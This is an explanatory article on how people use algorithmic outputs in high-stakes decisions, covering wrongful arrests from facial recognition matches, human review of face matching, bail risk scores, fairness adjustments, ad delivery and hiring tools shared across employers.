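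An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a grainy surveillance photograph through a statewide face search system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Police then put his photograph in a line-up, and a restaurant employee picked it. Police could have refused to search with such a poor picture, or required some other link to the crime before treating Dillon as a suspect.

Jacksonville Beach police used that to obtain an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, they did not tell the court that a McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town, or that a search of number plate records had not found his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. Dillon spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release, and lost income during months of prosecution.

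The software had influenced the line-up that seemed to confirm its match independently. Dillon was included because the software had found that he resembled the man in the footage, while the other photographs showed people chosen to fill the places. Suppose one face match in ten is correct, and witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 70 percent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, being picked raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 10 to 44 percent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 60 percent of the time, being picked raises that chance only to about 11 percent. A better algorithm may make this problem worse, because the wrong people it returns may look even more like the culprit.

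The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates the search system used in the case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search, and the Jacksonville Beach police sought the warrant. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the failures in Jacksonville to police who treated candidate matches as grounds for arrest. The ACLU reports that another man, from North Carolina, spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match.

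When one organisation passes a face match to another, it can leave out the warning that it is only a match. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as a woman already under investigation in the first county. No detective checked whether Williams had been in Maryland at the time of the frauds.

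Under the New York Police Department's written rule, a face match is "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". But in April 2025, after a face search and a photo line-up, its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, a difference they could have noticed without understanding the software.

The department doesn't always follow its own rules on face searches. Its Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, around a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which cites the news site Patch. Against department policy, investigators also searched with photographs of well-known people in place of a suspect's, so even a perfect algorithm would have searched for the wrong face.

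### What the count of wrongful arrests shows

In April 2024, the ACLU knew of seven wrongful arrests that followed false face matches, and in June 2026 it knew of 15. At least two of the additional cases were older arrests that came to light later, so the increase does not mean that such arrests became twice as common. Yu and Wessler name 14 people, and police had arrested nine of them by April 2024, when the ACLU knew of only seven cases. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, but she became the fourteenth known case only in 2026.

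The 14 cases are spread evenly by date of arrest, with two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. The software improved greatly over those years, so the steady number of arrests suggests that better software did not reduce the harm. This evidence is weak, because more arrests from recent years may still surface and the number of searches each year is unknown.

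Other organisations give lower counts. The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of at least nine in March, and in November CaraComp attributed a figure of at least seven confirmed misidentifications to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Some of the difference probably reflects the dates of the counts, since old figures can circulate for years. The criteria also affect the totals. A count limited to police searches might leave out Kimberlee Williams, because nobody has established who ran the search that produced her name. All of these counts exclude people whom police stopped or questioned but did not arrest. For example, London police detained the anti-knife campaigner Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a live face recognition camera misidentified him.

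Defenders of the technology can fairly point out that 15 wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, but nobody has a national total of searches. The rate would be one known wrongful arrest per 67,000 searches if US police ran one million over those years, and one per 667,000 if they ran ten million. New York's one known wrongful arrest of 2025 can't be reliably compared with the 26,000 analyses, because that figure covers a single division, which may not have run the search that led to Trevis Williams's arrest.

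Dividing wrongful arrests by the number of searches may also be misleading. Most searches lead to no arrest, so the rate can be low even if a large share of the arrests are wrongful. For someone police arrest after a match, the relevant figure is the share of such arrests that are wrongful.

### Rite Aid

Shops have used face recognition with even fewer checks. Rite Aid used it in hundreds of its pharmacies between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint of December 2023 describes a gallery of tens of thousands of people, many enrolled from poor security camera or phone pictures. When the software reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

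Over five days, Rite Aid's system produced more than 900 alerts for one enrolled person in more than 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. No one could have visited all of those stores in that time. Like the police who arrested Dillon, Rite Aid failed to check whether the person could have been there. Employees in several stores asked customers to leave because of these alerts.

False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones, according to the complaint. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement with a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. A shop can throw somebody out without a warrant, and the encounter may be over in minutes, so no prosecutor or judge has a later chance to catch the mistake.

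### Whether a corroboration rule removes the risk

Police departments often respond to these cases by saying that a match is only a lead and that officers must find other evidence before arresting anyone. This rule would prevent nearly all of these wrongful arrests if officers always found evidence independent of the match. The known cases show two ways the rule fails.

Officers may ignore the rule. The report that led Detroit police to Robert Williams in 2020 carried a printed warning that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Officers may also follow the rule but rely on evidence that isn't independent. Yu and Wessler find that tainted line-ups led to at least seven of the 14 known arrests, so in those cases officers had something that looked like corroboration. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the same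 two photographs, already knowing that the software had matched them.

Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams restricts how police use line-ups after a face match. Police there may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. They may put someone in a line-up because of a match only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used a face match to obtain a warrant. Indiana has since put a similar restriction on warrants into state law.

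Detroit's rule is much stronger than New York's. On the ACLU's account, it would have kept Dillon out of the line-up, because police had only the match to connect him to Jacksonville Beach. But the rule only requires evidence in favour of an arrest. An officer with one weak piece of supporting evidence could satisfy it and still ignore evidence against the arrest. In Dillon's case, police had such evidence and did not give it to the court. In another case on the ACLU's list, New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else. Detectives also won't know that the rule applies if they hear only that somebody "recognized" the suspect.

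How often officers follow a rule matters as much as its wording. In the invented police region, the old model led to six wrongful arrests a year. Suppose a strict rule prevents 80 percent of them wherever officers follow it. About one wrongful arrest a year remains if they always follow the rule, and about three remain if they ignore it in a third of cases. Even then, the rule helps as much as halving the software's false positive rate, and a police force can introduce it without waiting years for a new algorithm.

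There is little evidence so far of what the settlement has achieved. Detroit police made three of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. At the earlier pace, about one more would have been expected in the following two years, so there was roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if nothing had changed. Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. The audit could provide better evidence because it starts from the warrants police obtained, so it can include people who never found a lawyer or a journalist.

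## What happens when a person reviews the algorithm's output

The Home Office responds to worries about its face search by promising that trained people check the results. Psychologists have tested such checks, mostly by asking people to match faces. People who could see an accurate algorithm's answers did better than people working alone, but on average worse than the algorithm itself.

### How a reviewer can cancel a better model's gains

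A reviewer can waste a model's improvement by accepting its errors or by overruling its correct answers. The first problem is better known and often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. But a reviewer who accepts everything leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, while one who overrules correct answers can make the results worse than they would be with no reviewer.

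Suppose a model that compares pairs of photographs is right 99 percent of the time, and a person reviews 20,000 of its answers. Working alone, the reviewer would be right 85 percent of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model has made 200 errors, and the reviewer disagrees with 170 of them. The reviewer also disagrees with 2,970 of the model's 19,800 correct answers.

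| What the reviewer does | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the model | 0 | 0 | 200 | 99% |
| Overrules it in one disagreement in ten | 17 | 297 | 480 | 97.6% |
| Overrules it in every disagreement | 170 | 2,970 | 3,000 | 85% |

A reviewer who rarely intervenes still more than doubles the number of errors. If the reviewer always intervenes, the final decisions are 85 percent accurate regardless of the model's accuracy, so replacing a 90 percent accurate model with a 99 percent accurate one would not improve them.

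To do more good than harm here, the reviewer must be over 17 times as likely to act on a disagreement when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model were 90 percent accurate, 1.6 times would be enough. The reviewer of a better model therefore has to be more discerning and overrule it only with good reason to be sure.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested Australian passport staff on a task from their work. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for faces like an applicant's and returned a list of the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't in the list.

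The 24 officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1 percent of the time, and 48 untrained students and members of the public were right 47.6 percent of the time. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent but would never have caught a fraudulent application. The officers' years of service made no difference to their accuracy. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1 percent, mainly because they chose the wrong person less often.

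In a mugshot test, the algorithm had put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such benchmark scores to estimate how well the software and its users perform together. This is only a rough guide, because the result depends on the time limit and on how many lists contain the right person. They cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

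A powerful search also makes the reviewer's job harder, because software that can search a million faces finds closer lookalikes than researchers can pick by hand from a small collection. Participants made more errors than people had in earlier experiments that used hand-picked faces. The make-up of the gallery may matter too. Participants were slightly less accurate with white applicants than with others, the reverse of earlier findings. White and colleagues suggest that this is because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

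Reviewers may have to work with images much less clear than passport photographs. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to compare good mugshots with shrunken ones, using 320 pairs. Participants were right 50.7 percent of the time when the small image had ten pixels between the eyes and 35.9 percent of the time when it had five, but their confidence was 77 and 70.7 percent. The photographs in the UK police test had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Merino and colleagues also describe the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, in which two algorithms gave a police analyst 486 candidates. The analyst noted that the probe image was poor but still reported several features consistent with Williams's old driving licence photograph.

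### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

In many systems the reviewer sees the algorithm's verdict before forming their own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, analysed answers from 343 of 376 volunteers, who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, which they believed came from either a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the label "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

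Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 percent of the pairs that showed different people when the label was "same person", 17 percent with the opposite label, and 19 percent with no label. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces the same, much as an operator changes a threshold, but didn't make them noticeably worse at telling faces apart.

More volunteers distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer, but labels from both sources swayed them equally. Automation bias may therefore be part of a broader tendency to go along with an earlier opinion. If so, a second officer is a weaker safeguard when they know what the first one decided.

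Howard and colleagues' labels were right only half the time, far less often than a modern algorithm. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave participants a much more accurate assistant. In one experiment, 53 people judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the answers of a simulated system modelled on a real algorithm. They knew the system was right 97.6 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 percent, while a group without the system didn't improve.

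Anyone who copied every answer the system gave would have scored 97.6 percent. The aided participants made about 14 errors each on average, but the system made only two, so at least 12 of those 14 errors came from overruling a correct answer. Participants also tended to accept the system's errors. When it wrongly called two different people the same, they were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people judging the same pairs without the system, although there were only two such pairs. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system fail only on pairs that people usually find easy, and participants still often failed to correct it.

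Trust affects the balance between these two kinds of mistake. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people with a system that was 95 percent accurate. Participants averaged 82.2 percent accuracy alone and 91.3 percent with the system, and those who trusted it more than themselves tended to improve more. But three people who had made no mistakes alone made one, two and three mistakes with its help. They saw different pairs the second time, so this could be chance. Encouraging people to trust the system makes sense when it is more accurate than they are, but it also lets more of the system's errors through.

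Experience with an accurate system can also lead people to rely on it too much. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann in which participants first saw the system give a run of correct answers and received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the system more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Participants also used the system's answers when told to ignore them, which suggests that the printed warnings on police face-match reports may not be effective.

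Kokje and colleagues tested several interface changes with an algorithm that was about 93 percent accurate. They told 94 people that its accuracy was 95 percent, 70 percent or unknown, and found no significant difference between the three. Showing a similarity score as well as a verdict raised the accuracy of 75 other participants by 1.1 percentage points. The score helped only when the algorithm was right, so it didn't help people catch the algorithm's errors.

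The researchers also tested whether people stop noticing mismatches when these are rare, as at a border. When only 5 or 10 percent of pairs were mismatches, participants leaned more towards answering "match", but their overall accuracy didn't fall significantly. Each of these tests contained only two or four mismatches, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

Some interfaces also show information that has nothing to do with the face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 people two searches with three candidates each, none of whom was the person in the probe image. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a biographical detail: convictions for similar crimes, military service, or being in prison when the crime took place. Of the 84 people who chose somebody,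 51 percent chose the candidate with similar convictions. Another 26 percent chose the candidate who had supposedly been in prison at the time, perhaps because they noticed that he had been in prison but not that he was there during the crime.

In the other search, the candidates had random confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the suspect, but they chose all three about equally often. This does not prove that scores are harmless, because the faces were Black in the search with biographies and white in the search with scores, which may explain the difference between the results. Most participants also failed an attention check. The clearest finding is that people often choose somebody when no candidate is correct, as 57 percent did in the search with biographies and 74 percent in the one with scores.

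### Bail decisions

The volunteers in these experiments had little at stake, whereas a judge who releases a defendant before trial may face public anger if that person commits a crime. Kentucky has used scores to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011, as part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration and its cost, the state became one of the first to require judges to consider a risk assessment, The Intercept (2020) reported. From June of that year, judges also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from lower-risk defendants.

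Because the scores already existed, the economist Alex Albright could study the recommendation's effect separately from the prediction's. The recommendation increased decisions not to demand money by 50 percent. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice face less blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, an institution can greatly change what reviewers do without making the model more accurate.

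Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Selbst and colleagues had warned that judges could create such a disparity even if the tool had none. Suppose judges waived money bail for 40 percent of lower-risk defendants in both groups before the change, and for 64 percent of white and 56 percent of Black defendants afterwards. Both groups would be better off, but a gap of eight percentage points would have opened between them. The actual difference doesn't by itself prove that judges were prejudiced, since they may know things about a case that the score leaves out.

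More lenient decisions are not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because, when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk assessment's recommendations. Cases with and without recommendations were therefore alike on average, so any systematic difference in the decisions came from the recommendations. They report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail. Other judges might use the same tool differently.

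### Why removing group information may not help

If people use predictions in such different ways, making a prediction fairer may not make the decision fairer. A common repair is to remove gender or race from the model's inputs. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows how this can make decisions less fair when the decision-maker starts with exaggerated beliefs about group differences.

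In their model, the decision-maker wants to be accurate and updates their beliefs when they see a prediction. Let *Δ* be the true average difference between two groups that are otherwise alike, and *δ* the larger difference that the decision-maker expects. If an organisation applied the predictions automatically, leaving out the group would produce no gap, and including it would produce a gap of *Δ* on average. With a human decision-maker, a prediction that ignores the group corrects beliefs about people in general but contains nothing about the difference between groups, so the gap in the decisions remains *δ*. If the prediction includes the group, the expected gap in a simple version of the model is

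*w × δ + (1 − w) × Δ*

where *w* is the weight that the decision-maker gives to their earlier beliefs. The weight is smaller when the prediction draws on more data or the decision-maker is less sure of those beliefs.

Suppose men and women both average 70 on a test, but an assessor expects 65 for men and 55 for women. The assessor gives these expectations a quarter of the weight and the test results the rest. After seeing only a combined average of 70, the assessor raises both estimates, to 72.5 for men and 62.5 for women, and the gap is still ten points. If the assessor instead sees that men and women each average 70, the estimates become 68.75 and 66.25, and the gap shrinks to 2.5 points.

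Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples. It doesn't apply to someone whose beliefs are so fixed that no data could change them. The model also doesn't describe someone who knowingly favours one group, because that person isn't trying to be accurate.

They then ran an experiment in which 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score from earlier test-takers. Some saw an average for men and women combined, while others saw one for the test-taker's own gender. Women had actually done better than men. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the population of test-takers, participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, the gap between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable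 from zero.

The result changes when the men and women have the same mix of ages and education. Participants given combined averages then rated the two groups about equally, while those given separate averages rated women higher. The separate averages made the ratings more accurate but widened the gap between men and women. Whether they made the ratings fairer depends on whether fairness means equal ratings or accurate ones. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary.

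Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The bail research supports this claim, but the claim is too strong for face matching, where accurate algorithms improved people's answers, though by less than they could have.

### When human review helps

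A person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone if they are good at different cases and the person knows which cases those are. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease. The example has two equally common kinds of patient, and the figures are average errors in grades. The last two columns show the errors when doctors give their own judgement 90 percent of the weight for one kind of patient and 10 percent for the other. The first of these two columns comes from the paper, and the second reverses the weights.

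| Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor relies on own judgement for kind A | Doctor relies on own judgement for kind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Kind B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Doctors who rely on themselves for patients of kind A, where they are weakest, do worse with the algorithm than without it. If they rely on themselves for kind B instead, the combination does better than either the doctor or the algorithm alone, but patients of kind B are still slightly worse off than with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, at least one group is worse off in this way whenever the combination beats both.

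Review can also be worthwhile when it lowers overall accuracy, if one kind of error does much more damage than the other. Suppose police reviewers can reject a match but cannot add one, and they perform like Howard and colleagues' volunteers who saw the label "same person". They would reject 75 percent of false matches and 28 percent of correct ones. In the invented police region, false matches that reach detectives would fall from 240 a year to 60. The police might reasonably accept losing more than a quarter of their correct leads to avoid arresting innocent people. Real reviewers may do worse, because a search of a large gallery returns closer lookalikes.

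The best-supported design takes separate judgements from the person and the algorithm and combines them in a weighted average. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier research in which the combined judgement was more accurate than either one alone. The person's judgement is most useful if it is independent, so they must record it before seeing the algorithm's answer. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police combine judgements in this way.

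Hiding the algorithm's answer is not enough by itself, because it would protect reviewers from a false "same person" label but also deprive them of help from an algorithm that is usually right. Reviewers lose nothing useful, however, if the software hides irrelevant information, such as a candidate's criminal record, while they compare faces. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding such information, shuffling the candidates, hiding the scores at least until the reviewer has decided, and having a second person check the match without knowing the first person's verdict.

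They didn't test these safeguards, but they cite a fingerprint experiment that supports shuffling. Itiel Dror and colleagues randomly reordered the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners declared a match more often with whichever print was at the top, whether or not it was the correct one. This is good evidence that the order influences experts, but it doesn't show how much more accurate they would be if they knew the order meant nothing.

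Choosing better reviewers may help more than changing the screen. Individual passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment scored from 20 to 85 percent, so an agency could test its staff and give the work to those who do well. White and colleagues also suggest adding known matches to real candidate lists to measure how often staff miss them. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened, to measure how often reviewers choose an innocent person.

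In most of these experiments, the reviewer saw only the faces and the algorithm's output. A detective can also find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime, and a doctor can talk to the patient. People affected by a decision often have such information themselves. Narayanan names the lack of explanations and appeals as a main cause of harm from automated decisions, especially where governments have used flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud. An official who hears an appeal can ask for evidence the algorithm never had, which is more useful than having a person check the same two photographs again.

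## Hiring: ranking tools, recruiters and employers who share a vendor

Several decisions determine who gets a job offer. An advertising platform chooses who sees the vacancy, and some of those people apply. Software scores the applicants, a recruiter picks a few from the ranked list, and a manager makes the offer. Companies and regulators have mostly tried to make these steps fairer one at a time, but a correction at one step can have little effect on who remains after the next. And when many employers buy the same software, they may all reject some of the same applicants without any one employer noticing.

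### Who sees the advertisement

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled allegations by the US Department of Justice that its advertising system discriminated in showing people housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System, and later extended it voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit. For each group *g*, let *E* be the group's share of all the advertisements recently shown to people the advertiser could have reached, and *D* its share of the views of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

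*V = ½ × Σ |E_g − D_g|*

If men and women each have a share *E* of 50 percent, but women account for 60 percent of an advertisement's views, the variance is 10 percent. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to close the gap. The software tries to close it by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for different users.

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches on the correction. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose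 by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-care advertisement, both groups saw it less with the correction.

A platform could also meet the settlement's target while helping few people. The target counts views instead of viewers, so Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The target also gives small advertisements as much weight as large ones. It requires a racial variance of at most 10 percent for 81 percent of housing advertisements with 1,000 or more views. In a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19 percent had 79 percent of the views, so a platform could meet a target like this without correcting the advertisements that get most of the views. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta does this.

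The correction seems to do much less for job advertisements than for housing ones. Without it, 60 to 65 percent of the hair-care advertisement's audience was Black. The housing label reduced this to 43 or 44 percent, but with a job or credit label it was still 55 to 60 percent. The settlement's targets don't apply to jobs, so Meta may use looser ones. This part of the study tested only one advertisement, which was not for a job, on three audiences, so results for real vacancies may differ.

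The lost reach was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, splitting each budget equally among them. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, for the same money.

### How a corrected score can leave hires unchanged

Suppose 300 women and 700 men apply for ten jobs, and software shortlists 100 of them. The software marks people down for career breaks, which more of the women have had. A recruiter then offers the jobs to the ten shortlisted people with the longest unbroken work histories. When the vendor learns that its score disadvantages women, it removes the penalty, and ten women replace the ten men at the bottom of the shortlist.

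| Stage | Women, old score | Men, old score | Women, corrected score | Men, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 |
| Shortlisted | 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Share of applicants shortlisted | 6.7% | 11.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Offered a job | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Share of shortlist offered a job | 10% | 10% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The software now shortlists women and men at the same rate, but the same ten people get the jobs. The women it added to the shortlist had career breaks, and the recruiter also ranks people with breaks last. Anyone who examined each step separately would have blamed the software before the correction, because the recruiter chose 10 percent of the shortlisted women and 10 percent of the shortlisted men. After the correction they would blame the recruiter, whose rule hasn't changed. If the recruiter had picked at random from the shortlist, the correction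 would have raised the expected number of women hired from two to three.

### What recruiters do with rankings and recommendations

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten people, based on real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Every list had seven men and three women, and the participant chose four people in order of preference. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were near the bottom. Others saw a random order, or a "fair" order that put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

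| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, random | First choice, fair | All four choices, TaskRabbit order | All four choices, random | All four choices, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order had a large effect on first choices but a small one on all four choices together. The same ranking could matter much more to an employer with one vacancy than to an employer with four. Random order produced half to two-thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's order.

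The fair order helped most when the women's profiles resembled the men's. On a list where nobody had much experience, it raised women's share of the four choices for help with moving from 11.9 to 21.6 percent. On another list, the men had completed far more tasks, and women's share for the same job rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. The fair order also did little on a list where the women had strong profiles and already received almost half of the choices, and their share for event staffing fell slightly, from 49.2 to 46.9 percent. Sühr and colleagues suggest that participants were already balancing their choices by gender. In a sample of 100 written explanations, about one in eight described doing so deliberately.

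Participants' ideas about who suits a job also mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment with the genders swapped, giving three men the profiles that had belonged to the three women. On the list where the minority had less experience, the fair order raised the men's share of choices for moving jobs from 15.3 to 23.3 percent, a gain of eight percentage points, compared with two for the women. Only about 60 people saw each version, so this difference could be due to chance. Across all the lists, however, participants were less willing to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing.

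A ranking suggests whom to consider first, but some tools tell the recruiter whom to pick. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in such recommendations. Their 528 online participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help, then saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The moderate bias imitated that of real language models, while the severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

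For high-status jobs, participants chose more white than non-white candidates 49 percent of the time, both without recommendations and with neutral ones. This rose to 75 percent when the recommendations moderately favoured white candidates, and to 90 percent when they severely favoured them. When the recommendations severely favoured non-white candidates, participants favoured those candidates about 91 percent of the time. The effect was somewhat weaker for low-status jobs, at 85 or 86 percent.

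These percentages measure how often one group got the majority of the interviews, not its share of them. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so when participants favoured white candidates 90 percent of the time, white candidates received about 63 percent of the interviews. That is still a serious disadvantage for the equally qualified candidates in the other group, and even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them. Uninformative labels also swayed people in the face-matching experiments.

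The experiment also supports fixing the tool. Participants treated the groups about equally when the recommendations were neutral, so removing the bias from the recommendations would have removed most of it from the choices. Fixing the tool would have helped more here than in the TaskRabbit experiment, probably because the candidates here were alike and participants had no strong preference of their own. Neither experiment used professional recruiters or involved real hiring.

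Studies of real employers show that screening software can change who gets hired, though not always for the better. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites Bo Cowgill's field experiment on résumé screening at a single employer, and research by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li on how much discretion managers should have. Both suggest that following an algorithm's recommendations can lead employers to better applicants or to people with less traditional backgrounds. But Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis found that, at a large company with many sites, decisions made with algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgement alone.

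These studies are about adopting an algorithm or following its advice, not correcting one already in use. LinkedIn did test the fair ranking method on its own site, but according to Sühr and colleagues, the published analysis covered business measures, not whether outcomes became more equal.

### When employers share a screening tool

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another, but the second application helps less if the same software judges it. In 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

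US regulators commonly judge a hiring procedure by the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Suppose five employers each recommend 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. The ratio is 0.83, so all five pass. If they decide independently, about 1 percent of the first group (0.4 to the fifth power) and 3 percent of the second are rejected by all five. If they use the same model with the same threshold, each employer's selection rates are unchanged, but all five reject the same people, who make up 40 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second.

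*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raised the concern that shared algorithms would make outcomes uniform in this way, and Bommasani and colleagues later found some evidence of it in real decisions. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the vendor's database. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, only 42 of which served more than one employer. But applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so a single performance may count in many applications.

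On average, the models rejected 42 percent of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate would have left about 3 percent of the first group and almost nobody in the second without a recommendation.

The researchers compared these results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison has limited value because the study's designers made the fictitious résumés about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful employers judging separately would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good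 the applicants were, so they can't say how much of the pattern is unfair.

When the vendor, pymetrics, ran about 940 of the applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each of them, so no one was shut out completely. But people apply to only a few jobs. In a simulation where applicants chose among positions related to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

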